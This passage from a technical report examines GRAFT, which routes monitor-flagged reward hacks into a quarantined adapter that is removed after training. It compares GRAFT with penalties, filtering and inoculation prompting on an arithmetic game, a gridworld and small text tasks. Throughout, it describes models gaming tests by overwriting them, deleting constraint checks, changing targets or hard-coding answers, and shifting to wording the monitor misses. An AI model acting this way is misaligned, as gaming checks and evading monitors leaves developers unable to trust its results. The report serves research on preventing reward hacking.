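and a constant subtracted from every reward adds nothing on average. But the shared weights see only the unflagged answers, whose probabilities sum to less than 1. Let $P_u$ be the probability that an answer is unflagged, $\bar{r}_u$ the average reward of unflagged answers, and $b$ the baseline. Leaving aside clipping, the KL term and the scaling by length and standard deviation, the expected direction for the shared weights is

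$$
\nabla_{\theta_R}\big(P_u\bar{r}_u\big)-b\,\nabla_{\theta_R}P_u
= P_u\nabla_{\theta_R}\bar{r}_u+\big(\bar{r}_u-b\big)\nabla_{\theta_R}P_u .
$$

The first term makes unflagged answers better. The second changes how common they are and, unlike the first, depends on the baseline. In the group of eight, $\bar{r}_u$ is 0.5, so the standard baseline of 0.75 gives the second term a factor of −0.25. The update then makes unflagged answers rarer and flagged hacks more common, so the shared weights would learn to produce flagged hacks without training on any.

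GRAFT sets the baseline $b$ to the sample average of the unflagged rewards, so the second term disappears, apart from sampling error. Removing that term seems a stronger reason for choosing this baseline than stability. The remaining update points in the same direction as the one filtering would give the same weights, and differs only in scale. In the example, the advantages are ±1.155 in one case and ±1 in the other. So if the shared weights learn less from undetected hacks under GRAFT than under filtering, the quarantine must be responsible, either by changing which answers the model samples or by changing the gradient of those answers.

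Ward and colleagues' argument holds approximately for the two adapters together. Lowering the baseline pushes the shared weights away from flagged hacks and, given the factor of 2, pushes the quarantine towards them by the same amount. If the two adapters influence the output equally, these effects cancel before ablation, and removing the quarantine leaves only the shared weights' push away from hacks.

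Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) reach a related result in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. When a model learns from answers another policy sampled, a constant shift in the baseline changes what the model learns and can make it more cautious about kinds of answers that are scarce in the data. The deployed model in GRAFT also learns mainly from answers it did not sample. The theorems do not carry over directly, because they assume a fixed sampling policy and a KL penalty, while the pre-ablation model keeps changing and the 8-billion-parameter runs have no KL penalty.

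### Why the quarantine's gradient is doubled

An unflagged episode trains both adapters, while a flagged one trains only the quarantine adapter. If the coefficients were 1 and 0, a flagged hack would therefore get about half the total reinforcement of an undetected hack with the same reward. In the group of eight, the undetected hack receives a push of 1.155 in each adapter, or 2.31 in total, and the flagged hack would receive 1.155.

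The pre-ablation model would then learn undetected hacks faster than flagged ones. It also generates the next round of training episodes, so undetected hacks would make up a growing share of them. The monitor would then act as a reward signal, even though the reward was unchanged. Doubling the quarantine's gradient on flagged episodes brings their total back to 2.31.

Ward and colleagues note that the factor of 2 is right only when the adapters have the same number of parameters. But adapters of equal size may still differ in influence. If, later in training, a gradient step in the quarantine changes the probability of a hack more than the same step in the shared weights, doubling overcompensates and flagged hacks grow faster than undetected ones. This is the safer error for leakage, because flagged hacks do not update the shared weights. If the quarantine had less influence than the shared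 weights, training would again favour undetected hacks.

### Why Adam needs a change

Adam would undo much of this scaling. For each weight, it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves the weight by an amount proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. Multiplying all of a weight's gradients by a constant scales $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by the same factor, so the step stays the same.

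In a simplified case with no anchors, every episode pushes a given weight in each adapter by 1, and the monitor flags half the episodes. After masking and doubling, the average gradient is 0.5 for the shared weight and 1.5 for the quarantined one. Ordinary Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so both weights take a full step, and the shared weight moves as far as if all the episodes had trained it. If the monitor flagged nine tenths of the episodes, the remaining tenth would still move the shared weight by a full step, and any undetected hacks would be in that tenth.

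Ward and colleagues therefore take the two averages from different gradients. They compute $m$ from the routed gradient $g_X$, and $v$ from the unrouted gradient $\bar{g}_X$, which sets the coefficients 0 and 2 back to 1. If angle brackets stand for a running average, each weight then moves in proportion to

$$
\frac{\langle g_X\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle \bar{g}_X^{\,2}\rangle}}.
$$

In the simplified case, $\bar{g}_X$ is 1 for both weights, so the shared weight takes half a step and the quarantined weight one and a half. The total is two steps, as it would be without routing.

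In GRAM, Roland and colleagues gave each set of weights its own copy of Adam, following Shilov and colleagues. Separate copies alone do not solve the problem, because each copy still normalises by the gradients its own weights received. The problem may be less serious on a fixed dataset, where the share of flagged text does not have to change during training. In reinforcement learning, that share can rise from almost nothing to a large part of every batch as the model learns to hack.

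### Why the adapters are extra neurons

The most common way to fine-tune a large model with limited compute is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. When Ward and colleagues tried LoRA adapters, hacking separated less cleanly between the quarantined and shared weights. They give no figures for this comparison but offer an explanation based on an extreme case.

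Suppose the two adapters were unrestricted matrices $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_F$, both added to the same frozen matrix $W$. The layer computes $y=(W+\Delta_R+\Delta_F)x$, and for any loss $L$,

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_R}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x^{\top}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_F}.
$$

The shared and quarantined adapters receive identical gradients on every example, whatever they have already learned. Training on an undetected hack would therefore change both in the same way, and ablation would remove only the quarantined copy. The quarantined adapter always takes half of the update, so absorption, in which it would take a larger share, is impossible in this case.

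Real LoRA adapters are restricted to a product of two factors, $\Delta_R=A_RB_R$. If $G$ is the gradient above, the gradient of $A_R$ is $GB_R^{\top}$ and that of $B_R$ is $A_R^{\top}G$. Two adapters can therefore learn different things when their factors differ, even though their gradients are calculated from the same $G$. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of the problem to build up even at low rank. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on LessWrong, describes an experiment that relied on such differences. Its author started two LoRA adapters from different values and used no labels to route examples. This suppressed about 63 per cent of the hacking, less than methods with labelled examples did.

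An adapter made of neurons has its own hidden activations, and its gradient depends on them. If $h_F$ is the vector of activations in the quarantine, the gradient of its output matrix is

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{down},F}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,h_F^{\top}.
$$

The shared adapter has the same expression with $h_R$. If training on flagged hacks has made neurons in the quarantine activate when the model is about to tamper with a test, those neurons also activate on some undetected hacks. Their output weights then receive a large gradient, while the shared adapter's output weights receive one only where its own neurons are active. The quarantine can therefore take more than half of the update, as absorption requires. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because nothing in it keeps the shared neurons inactive on hacks.

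Roland and colleagues found little difference between feed-forward modules and low-rank adapters in pretraining. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the argument against LoRA. That argument concerns unflagged examples, which train both adapters, and all the text in their comparison was correctly labeled.

### Anchor updates

Without the second step of the procedure, the deployed model never generates a training episode, and training never directly optimises its outputs. The shared weights still change, but always in the direction that improves the model with the quarantined weights still in place, so their performance once those weights are removed is a by-product.

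Ablating the quarantine can harm the model even if the shared weights have learned no hacking. During training, the shared adapter in a late layer received only inputs that the quarantine in earlier layers helped produce, and ablation changes those inputs. The quarantine may also have learned part of the honest task, since unflagged episodes train both adapters, and ablation removes that part along with the hacks. In the virology experiment, removing the quarantine severely damaged the model's general predictions.

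Anchor updates train the deployed model directly. Earlier work on gradient routing, including SGTM, also trained models partly with the quarantine off. In GRAFT, the deployed model also generates the anchor episodes, so this part of its training is on-policy. No anchor episode carries a flag, so the updates use standard GRPO advantages. In the arithmetic game, leaving out the anchor updates made no significant difference, but in some of the smaller environments it made the deployed model much worse at the intended task.

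The anchor environment must be one where hacking does not earn a high reward. When an undetected hack in a target episode changes the shared weights, the quarantine is active and can account for some of the behaviour. Anchor episodes run without the quarantine, so if a hack earns a high reward there, the update strengthens it in the deployed model itself, which then hacks more in the next anchor round.

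For the arithmetic game, Ward and colleagues use medium and hard LeetCode programming problems that cannot be hacked, which make up one episode in 17. For the 135-million-parameter model, they struggled to design a separate environment that was useful but different enough from the target, so they use the target environment and subtract a penalty of 2 from flagged anchor episodes. This brings back the incentive that routing is meant to avoid, because the deployed model now gets more reward for hacks that the monitor misses, though only in one episode in five. If every episode were an anchor, this version would be ordinary training with a reward penalty, so the proportion of anchors determines where it falls between routing and penalty training.

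Developers who want GRAFT because hacks are hard to detect may find it equally hard to certify that an environment has none. Ward and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to verify easier tasks and use those as anchors.

### The supervised version

For supervised fine-tuning, Ward and colleagues keep the coefficients, the adapters and the modified Adam, and replace the rest. The episodes come from a fixed dataset instead of the model, and the loss is cross-entropy. There is no reward or advantage, so the program skips step 4. Known hacks train only the quarantined adapter, with a coefficient of 2. A random 1 per cent of the remaining examples are anchors, and the rest train both adapters.

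Supervised fine-tuning does not compute advantages, so it avoids the baseline problem. Flagging one example does not change the weight of any other, and an undetected hack always counts as one example to imitate. In GRPO, an undetected hack's weight depends on the rest of its group. It was 1.155 in the group of eight and 2.07 in the group of 16, and it would be zero if the hack were the only unflagged answer.

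The factor of 2 also matters less in supervised training, where it determines how quickly the quarantined weights learn from flagged examples but cannot change which examples come next. In reinforcement learning, it keeps the pre-ablation model from drifting towards undetected hacks and then sampling more of them.

Ward and colleagues draw anchors at random from the unflagged data, much of which consists of hacks, so some anchor updates directly teach the deployed model to hack. They consider a small amount of this acceptable because the number of hacks in a fixed dataset cannot grow as the model learns.

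## Arithmetic puzzles with editable tests: an 8-billion-parameter model

Ward and colleagues ran their largest reinforcement learning experiment in Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game from Khalifa and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and compared GRAFT with six other ways of training it.

### Three kinds of hack

One of Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles gives the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57. A model can cheat on it in three ways:

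- Trivial test substitution: the model replaces the test function with one that always passes. A 7-billion-parameter model did this and left the expression empty.
- Constraint removal: the model deletes the check that each number appears exactly once. The test would then accept 83 − 10 − 10 − 6, which uses 10 twice and leaves out 96.
- Problem substitution: the model changes the numbers or the target and solves the easier puzzle. A 3-billion-parameter model changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

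Every prompt in Ward and colleagues' main experiment allows all three. Their monitor flags only trivial tests. An answer counts as an honest solution only if it passes both the test the model returned and a held-out copy of the original test.

### Teaching the model to hack first

Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on recorded solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues kept every solution that passed the test returned with it, a common way to filter such data, so they also kept the hacks.

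Qwen3-8B needs this priming. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack, and Qwen3-8B was not one of them. After priming, its hack rate peaked between 80 and 90 per cent during training. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a 3-billion-parameter model primed with a higher proportion of hacks (10 per cent of the recorded solutions). By the end of ordinary reinforcement learning, its hack rate was above 96 per cent, even with a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

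Priming also seems to influence which hack a model learns. In Khalifa and colleagues' breakdown of two models' hacks, the primed model almost always overwrote the test, while the unprimed one always changed the target. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, priming therefore probably favours the hack that the monitor flags. If the recorded solutions had mostly removed the constraint, hacks would have been harder for the same monitor to detect.

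Qwen3-8B's hack rate of 4.7 per cent after priming breaks down as follows:

| Kind of hack | Share of the primed model's answers | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial test substitution | 2.0% | Yes |
| Constraint removal | 1.6% | No |
| Problem substitution | 0.8% | No |
| Other | 0.4% | No |

The parts add up to slightly more than 4.7 because of rounding. More than half of these hacks are of kinds the monitor misses.

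Ward and colleagues treat the primed model as the frozen base, so this tendency to hack is in weights that neither adapter can change and that ablation does not affect. The shared adapter can still learn to counteract the tendency, for example by making honest answers more likely.

The priming makes hacking appear reliably, which a comparison of methods needs, but Wong and colleagues warn that it may change how results transfer to new environments. They built environments where a 4-billion-parameter model learns to hack without priming. Khalifa and colleagues found a simpler remedy for their 7-billion-parameter model. When they removed the hacks from the recorded solutions before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning. A developer who can find and remove the hacks in the recorded data would have little need for a quarantine in this game.

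### Penalties and other baselines

Ward and colleagues trained GRAFT with eight random seeds and each baseline with three. They measured the hack rate on prompts where hacking is possible, and the solve rate in a clean version of the game, where the model has no files to edit and so cannot hack.

With no intervention, the model learned to replace the tests with trivial ones in most episodes. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the average solve rate fell far below that of the primed model.

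A penalty can prevent this if its detector catches every hack. Hacks in this game always involve tampering with a file, so comparing the returned files with the originals is enough to detect them. Khalifa and colleagues used this check to penalise hacks, cutting the reward by a quarter, a half or three quarters. Each penalty brought the 7-billion-parameter model's hack rate below 20 per cent while the model kept improving at the puzzles, and larger penalties reduced hacking more.

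Ward and colleagues' penalty depended on a monitor that detects only trivial tests. The model stopped substituting trivial tests and learned to remove the constraint check instead, in about 26 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.6 per cent for the primed model. The size of the penalty made little difference.

A developer with the same monitor would probably not notice. Ward and colleagues simulated how a developer would choose a model by scoring each trained model on its proxy reward minus twice its rate of flagged hacks. The highest-scoring baseline was a model trained with a penalty. It hacked in 28 per cent of episodes but, judging by its flagged hack rate, did not appear to hack at all. This shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors in which penalties fail.

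Two of the other baselines make the model more inclined to hack during training and then remove the cause at test time. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt includes an order or permission to rewrite the test. If the model already hacks because of the prompt, training puts less pressure on it to learn to hack without that prompt. Ward and colleagues tried several wordings, used the monitor to choose candidates, and report the best. Preventative steering instead adds a vector to the model's internal activations. Ward and colleagues computed this vector as the difference between the average activations on hacks and on other answers. Both methods reduced hacking without eliminating it, and both left the model worse at the puzzles than GRAFT did.

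Khalifa and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting. Their Qwen3-8B hacked almost always with the instruction and almost never without it. Their instruction named the loophole explicitly, but the two experiments also differ in other ways, so the wording may not explain the better result. The method also held back honest performance in their 7-billion-parameter model early in training, and the model recovered only partly.

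Damani and colleagues used a different method that needs no hack monitor. They trained a second model to distinguish recorded solutions from the first model's answers, and multiplied the reward for each answer by the second model's estimated probability that the answer was a recorded one. Hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, ending at 1 per cent. They explain that once hacks become common in the first model's answers, the second model can use them to identify those answers, which then lose their reward. The method requires recorded solutions that are mostly honest.

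### The same adapters with and without routing

The most useful baseline for judging gradient routing is GRAFT without the routing. Ward and colleagues ignored the monitor, trained both adapters on every target episode, and then deleted one. The resulting model solved as many puzzles as the GRAFT model but hacked in roughly 22 per cent of episodes, so adding a second adapter and deleting it is not enough to prevent hacking.

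The comparison between GRAFT and its version without routing is also the fairest in the experiment, because both used a learning rate of 0.000167. Ward and colleagues tuned the rate separately for most methods, using only what a developer could observe. The penalty and steering baselines ended up with 0.0005, three times as high, and inoculation prompting used that rate without tuning of its own. GRAFT's lower rate could explain some of the difference between it and these baselines, but not the gap between its result and the 22 per cent for the version without routing.

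With routing on, the model replaced the tests with trivial ones in up to 38 per cent of episodes before ablation. Ablation removed almost all of the hacking. Ward and colleagues also ran the quarantined adapter alone on the frozen base model, and concluded that the hacking was entirely confined to the adapter by the end of training.

| Model | Seeds | Puzzles solved | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
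| Primed model, before reinforcement learning | – | 60.2% | 4.7% |
| GRAFT, after ablation | 8 | 79.2% ± 1.0 | 1.6% ± 0.4 |
| GRAFT without anchor updates, after ablation | 3 | 77.8% ± 0.5 | 0.4% ± 0.4 |

The intervals are standard errors over the seeds. Without anchor updates, the deployed model hacked slightly less and solved slightly fewer puzzles. The hack rates differ by 1.2 points, or about two standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference because one condition has only three runs. The results do show that the low hack rate doesn't depend on the anchors. Ward and colleagues suspect that anchors would become critical in longer training, when the deployed model might lose the ability to write coherent answers without them.

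The solve rates in the table differ by 19 points, but Ward and colleagues elsewhere report a gain of roughly 16 points. They do not explain the discrepancy, which may come from using different prompts. The 16-point gain is for the clean version of the game, where the model has to attempt every puzzle honestly. If the table instead counts honest solutions on ordinary prompts, every puzzle the model hacked counts as unsolved. Solving all of those puzzles in the clean version would add 4.7 points for the primed model and 1.6 for the deployed model, reducing the difference from 19 points to 15.9. That is close to the reported 16, but it assumes that the model could solve every puzzle it had hacked, which is unlikely if it tends to hack the hard ones. Either way, the deployed model became much better at the task, by between 16 and 19 points.

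### How little the shared weights were tested

The fall from 4.7 to 1.6 per cent does not prove that nothing leaked, because the improved model also had fewer unsolved puzzles on which to cheat. A rough correction is to count hacks only among the answers that were not honest solutions. If both columns of the table refer to the same prompts, hacks made up 4.7 of 39.8 percentage points (about 12 per cent) in the primed model and 1.6 of 20.8 (about 8 per cent) in the deployed model. Hacking therefore became rarer even on the puzzles that the model failed to solve honestly, so hidden leakage was probably small.

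The reason for the small leakage is less clear. The monitor caught every trivial test, so no such hack in the target environment updated the shared weights. The absence of trivial tests after ablation shows that the mask worked as designed and that the shared weights did not acquire the behavior indirectly. Hacks that the monitor misses would be a harder test of gradient routing, but the monitor rarely missed one.

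At the primed model's rates, fewer than 30 of the 1,024 target episodes in the first round would be undetected hacks. Starting from the same low rates, constraint removal grew to 26 per cent under the penalty. Ward and colleagues report that undetected kinds of hack did not emerge in training under GRAFT, which they attribute to the reward that trivial tests already earned. They also report that the deployed model shows these hacks no more often than the primed model did.

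The experiment gives good evidence that routing can keep undetected hacks rare while the model trains on its own episodes, but very little evidence about how much each undetected hack changes the shared weights. There were so few undetected hacks that the hack rate would probably have been similar whether the quarantine absorbed most of each resulting update or none of it.

Ward and colleagues did not run filtering as a baseline in this game, which adds to the uncertainty. A filtered model would have shown whether constraint removal grows when the flagged hacks are simply missing from training. Without it, the quarantine's effect on undetected hacks has to be judged by comparison with the penalty, which changes the reward as well as what the weights learn.

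### When only half the prompts allow hacking

A setting that rewards cheating on every prompt is unusually harsh. Ward and colleagues repeated the experiment with half the prompts allowing no hacks. On those prompts, the environment grades only the expression and ignores any change to the numbers, the target or the test. The instructions include this rule, so the model can learn to hack on one kind of prompt and solve puzzles honestly on the other.

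When some prompts offered no hack, all the methods reached about the same solve rate in the clean version of the game. Even a model that hacked whenever it could still learned the arithmetic from the prompts without hacks. Much of GRAFT's lead in solve rate in the main experiment therefore came from hacking always being available.

GRAFT still hacked less than most baselines, but inoculation prompting matched it on both measures. Inoculation prompting is also much simpler, since it needs no extra adapters or modified optimizer and uses the monitor only before training, to help choose the prompt.

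A model trained with inoculation prompting could have a low hack rate on the standard prompt but a higher one when a user happens to write something similar to the training instruction. The LessWrong post *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes experiments in three set-ups in which the unwanted behaviour came back strongly under prompts related to the inoculation prompt or the task. Those experiments used other tasks, so they only suggest that the same could happen in the arithmetic game.

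### Hacks that carry over to other tasks

Absorption works only if what the quarantine learns from flagged hacks extends to other kinds of hacks. The arithmetic game offers little chance to see this, but Ward and colleagues also tested the trained models on programming problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and from LeetCode. They rewrote the problems to resemble the game, with a solution file and a test file, both of which the model could edit.

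Khalifa and colleagues had already found that hacking learned in the game spreads to such problems. Among Qwen3-8B's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, 3 per cent were hacks after priming and 17 per cent were hacks after reinforcement learning in the game. The model had learned to overwrite tests, but on HumanEval it cheated mostly by hard-coding the expected answers into its solutions.

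Ward and colleagues' results show which weights hold this tendency after training with a quarantine. Each baseline's hack rate below is the sum of the rates for the kinds of hack the researchers counted. HumanEval performance is the share of solutions that pass every test, and LeetCode performance is the average share of hidden tests passed.

| Model | HumanEval hacks | HumanEval performance | LeetCode hacks | LeetCode performance |
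|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primed model | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| No intervention | 29.2% | 44.6% | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| Penalty | 7.4% | 70.7% | 39.3% | 25.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 61.1% | 24.8% | 26.3% |
| GRAFT without routing | 3.0% | 72.5% | 24.5% | 29.0% |
| Anchor environment only | 0.7% | 75.1% | 8.8% | 46.4% |
| GRAFT, before ablation | 8.7% | 67.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, after ablation | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |

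On LeetCode, the GRAFT model hacked in 39.6 per cent of its answers before ablation and 9.9 per cent after, slightly below the primed model's 11.5 per cent. Most of the hacks before ablation were hard-coded answers, a kind of cheating that is impossible in the arithmetic game because each prompt is a single puzzle with no hidden tests. The quarantine had learned from overwritten tests in the arithmetic game but produced a different hack on LeetCode, so it must have acquired a broader tendency than writing a function that returns True, and ablation removed that tendency too.

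This is encouraging for absorption but doesn't test it. The LeetCode results show how the finished model behaves on new prompts, and nobody trained the model on the hard-coded answers to see which weights would change.

The strength of the effect also varied widely between runs. On LeetCode, the standard deviation across the eight seeds was 15.1 points before ablation and 1.0 after it. On HumanEval before ablation, it was 7.7 points, nearly as large as the average rate of 8.7 per cent.

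The low LeetCode hack rate after ablation is weaker evidence than it looks, because GRAFT's anchor updates had trained the shared weights on LeetCode problems that allowed no hacks. A model trained only on those anchors hacked in 8.8 per cent of its answers and performed far better than the GRAFT model, so the anchors may have helped keep hacking low on LeetCode regardless of the routing. The hack rate after ablation was also close to the primed model's on HumanEval, which was not an anchor environment, though the anchors may have helped with Python in general.

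The model's tendency to hack depends partly on the format of the prompts. Ward and colleagues tried five further variants that looked less like the training game. In a LeetCode variant that showed the tests but did not let the model edit them, the pre-ablation model still hard-coded answers 40.6 per cent of the time, against 12.3 per cent for the primed model. In the other four, its hacking rate was within roughly 2 percentage points of the primed model's. There was almost no hacking to remove in those four, but deleting the quarantine still lowered performance by 3 to 7 points, so the quarantine had also learned skills that the deployed model could have used.

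## Small environments where undetected misbehaviour keeps being sampled

In the arithmetic game, the model produced so few undetected hacks that the shared weights had little chance to learn from them. Two other sets of on-policy experiments are harder tests of the shared weights because unflagged misbehaviour continues throughout training and updates them each time. One uses a 2024 gridworld where Cloud and colleagues first tried gradient routing in reinforcement learning. The other uses six short text tasks on which Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter language model. In some of these tasks, the model kept producing undetected hacks until training ended.

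### Two experts and a gate

Cloud and colleagues place the agent, the diamond and the ghost at random on the grid and allow up to 32 moves. Reaching either the diamond or the ghost ends the episode. At the start of each episode, each of these two squares is independently supervised with probability $p$. If the agent ends on an unsupervised square, the training program receives only the information that the agent reached one of the two.

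The routed agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching either square, and a discount favours shorter paths. The reward does not discourage visits to the ghost, so the best policy is to walk to the nearer square. Because the squares are placed at random, that will be the ghost about half the time. With $p$ at 5 per cent, roughly 19 in 20 of those visits are unlabelled.

The agent's network has two sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that mixes them. For a state $s$, the mixture is

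$$
h(s)=\Gamma(s)\,E_D(s)+\big(1-\Gamma(s)\big)\,E_G(s),
$$

where $E_D$ is the diamond expert, $E_G$ is the ghost expert and $\Gamma(s)$ is the gate's output, a number between 0 and 1. A final layer turns $h(s)$ into probabilities for the four moves. Cloud and colleagues train the network with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method from 1992, and use the labels as follows:

- If the agent reaches a supervised diamond, the episode updates only the diamond expert, and an extra loss pushes the gate towards 1.
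- If it reaches a supervised ghost, the episode updates only the ghost expert, and the extra loss pushes the gate towards 0.
- All other episodes update both experts and the gate in the ordinary way.

After training, they fix the gate at 1, which removes the ghost expert. The final layer stays, even though it was trained on every ghost visit.

The gate also influences which expert learns from unlabelled episodes, so a few labels can sort many such episodes between the experts. Since $h$ is a weighted sum, the gradient at the diamond expert's output is $\Gamma$ times the gradient at $h$, and the ghost expert gets $1-\Gamma$ times it. If the labelled episodes have taught the gate to output 0.1 when the ghost is near, the ghost expert gets nine tenths of the gradient from an unlabelled visit to the ghost.

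With labels on only 1 per cent of squares, the diamond expert outperformed both baselines, filtering and a penalty for observed ghost visits. The sixfold reduction in supervision at the 5 per cent level understates the expert's advantage, because the baselines improve with more supervision largely by behaving well on supervised squares, which then make up more of the test environments.

Filtering did poorly for a reason specific to on-policy training. It drops every episode that ends on an unsupervised square but keeps those in which the agent reached nothing, because their outcome is known. At low levels of supervision, it therefore discards most of the successes and none of the failures. Below 40 per cent supervision, the filtered agent never learned the best behaviour, however long it trained. An idealised version of filtering, which has access to every outcome and trains on a random sample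 of episodes, eventually did. At 10 per cent supervision, this version needed three to four times as many training steps as routing to reach the same performance, but finished with a return about 0.2 higher.

The routed agent fell short because it still walked over the ghost when the ghost lay on its shortest path to the diamond. Cloud and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a distribution shift, because after ablation the diamond expert has to act in states that the ghost expert controlled during training.

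Cloud and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. With the gate held at 0.5, routing made the experts specialise early in training, but on average the specialisation faded. With a trainable gate and no routing, the experts did not specialise reliably. The gridworld is therefore a limited guide to GRAFT, which adds its two adapters together without a gate.

### Early stopping as a simpler alternative

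A LessWrong post from April 2026, *Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment*, questions how much of the gridworld result is due to weak baselines. In its rerun of the experiment, the agent trained with a penalty first got better and then worse, as it learned to exploit the gaps in supervision. The post then adds early stopping, a standard precaution in supervised learning, which here means keeping some labelled episodes out of training and choosing the version of the agent that scores best on them.

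With 1 per cent supervision and up to half of the labels set aside, the baseline came close to gradient routing over eight runs, but was slightly worse because its peak was lower. The authors chose the settings for this comparison by hand. They also compared the methods across levels of supervision, using random settings for early stopping, and found that they mostly performed about equally well. For the other methods, they estimated the average returns by eye from the published graph, so small differences mean little.

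The criticism weakens the claim that the gridworld needs gradient routing, but it applies less to reward hacking under a monitor with a blind spot. Early stopping works only if the held-out labels show when the agent begins to misbehave. In the gridworld, labels are always correct, and the only problem is that most episodes lack one. In the arithmetic game, a monitor that flags only trivial tests would miss the hacking of a model that deletes the constraint check, even on episodes held out of training. Early stopping also requires a period in which the agent has learned the task but not yet the misbehaviour.

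The post also objects to describing the experiment as scalable oversight, which means supervising systems on tasks that people struggle to judge. Debate and similar methods try to make the human supervisor more capable. The gridworld supervisor instead has a few reliable labels and many missing ones, which is closer to semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The post suggests two further baselines from that field, which are to train a reward model on the labelled episodes or to penalise the agent when its actions depend on whether it is supervised.

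### Six tasks with blind spots

Ward and colleagues designed their six text tasks so that a monitor catches some forms of a hack and never catches others. The difference lies in how the model words its answer, so the model can learn to use wording that the monitor misses. In every task, hacking earns a reward on only about half of the prompts, and a feature of the prompt distinguishes these from the rest. In the addition task, for example, the sum must exceed 1,000.

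| Task | Hack | Bonus | Hack the monitor misses | Initial hack rate | Initial rate of missed hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase | Repeat it more than once | 0.2 per extra copy, up to 1.0 | Copies with other words between them | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Add two numbers | Use "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | 0.1 per different word, up to 0.3 | Answers without "indeed" | 14.7% | 2.8% |
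| Sort a list | Copy the list unsorted | Depends on overlap, in practice up to 0.7–1.0 | Copies with commas or other text between the numbers | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Questions about objects | Same words as in addition | Same as in addition | Answers whose only such word is "indeed" | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Questions about cities | Same words as in addition | Same as in addition | Answers without "indeed" | 3.7% | 1.5% |
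| Questions with a persona | Use flattering words such as "lovely" or "beautiful" | 0.3 per different word, up to 0.9 | Answers without "beautiful" | 3.0% | 2.0% |

In four of the tasks, the monitor misses most of the hacks the model produces before training, though this proportion may change as the model trains. Ward and colleagues tuned the tasks so that ordinary training led to a high rate of flagged hacks, while a penalty failed to suppress the unflagged ones. They did not use GRAFT's results to tune the split between flagged and unflagged hacks, but their tuning does ensure that the quarantine has plenty of flagged hacks to learn from.

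All the methods use the same small adapters, which together are about 1.2 per cent of the base model's size. Training lasts between 500 and 2,000 steps, depending on the task. For the penalty baseline, Ward and colleagues chose a penalty of 2, 5 or 10 for each task based on the reward and the rate of flagged hacks, as a developer would.

### One word the monitor misses

Ward and colleagues' object_qa task asks questions about objects, such as what color a banana is. A correct answer earns 1.0. On color questions, each of the four filler words earns a further 0.1, so "A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" both earn 1.1. The monitor flags "actually" but misses "indeed" when it is the only filler word.

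A reward difference of 0.1 seems small next to the reward for a correct answer. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so once every answer in a group is correct, the bonus decides everything. Consider an invented group of four correct answers: two plain ones, one with "actually" and one with "indeed". Their advantages under each method are as follows, leaving out the penalty for drifting from the base model:

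| Method | Each plain answer | "Actually" | "Indeed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Filtering | −0.71 | – | +1.41 |
| Penalty of 10 | +0.57 | −1.73 | +0.59 |
| GRAFT | −0.67 | +1.33 | +1.33 |

With the penalty, the plain answers gain almost as much as the undetected hack until the model stops using the flagged words. After that, in a group of three plain answers and one with "indeed", the answer with "indeed" has an advantage of 1.73 and each plain answer has −0.58. Penalising and filtering therefore both lead towards "indeed". In Ward and colleagues' runs, the model trained with a penalty came to use it consistently.

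The table also shows that this task is hard for GRAFT. In the arithmetic game, an honest solution earned as much as a hack. Here the honest answer earns less, and the update pushes the shared weights away from it and towards "indeed" almost as strongly as under filtering.

The cap on the bonus helps GRAFT somewhat in this task. An answer needs three different filler words to earn the full 0.3, and any three of the four include at least two that the monitor flags. A model that earns the full bonus is therefore flagged every time, and its answers to color questions no longer update the shared weights. The cap doesn't help in the addition and city tasks, because "actually", "exactly" and "quite" together earn the full bonus without a flag.

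### Hacking after each kind of training

Filtering was missing from the experiment on the arithmetic game, so the six tasks provide the first direct comparison in a language model between routing flagged episodes and dropping them. Ward and colleagues trained each method with three seeds per task and present the rates as graphs. The overall pattern was:

| Method | Flagged hacks | Undetected hacks |
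|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Common | Common |
| Penalty | Rare | Common |
| Filtering | Rare | Common |
| GRAFT without routing, after ablation | Common | Common |
| GRAFT, before ablation | Common | Common |
| GRAFT, after ablation | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Before ablation, the GRAFT model hacked but did not learn to prefer the kinds of hack that the monitor misses, as expected from Ward and colleagues' argument about leaving the reward alone. Ablation then removed both the hacks the monitor misses and the ones it catches. GRAFT without routing kept hacking, as it had in the arithmetic game.

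This is better evidence about leakage than the arithmetic game provided. In tasks where the model kept producing undetected hacks before ablation, the low hack rate after ablation cannot be explained by such hacks being rare during training. Each of those hacks either changed the shared weights less, or changed them in a way that had little effect once the quarantined weights were removed. Ward and colleagues' evidence does not establish which, and absorption is only one of the explanations they consider.

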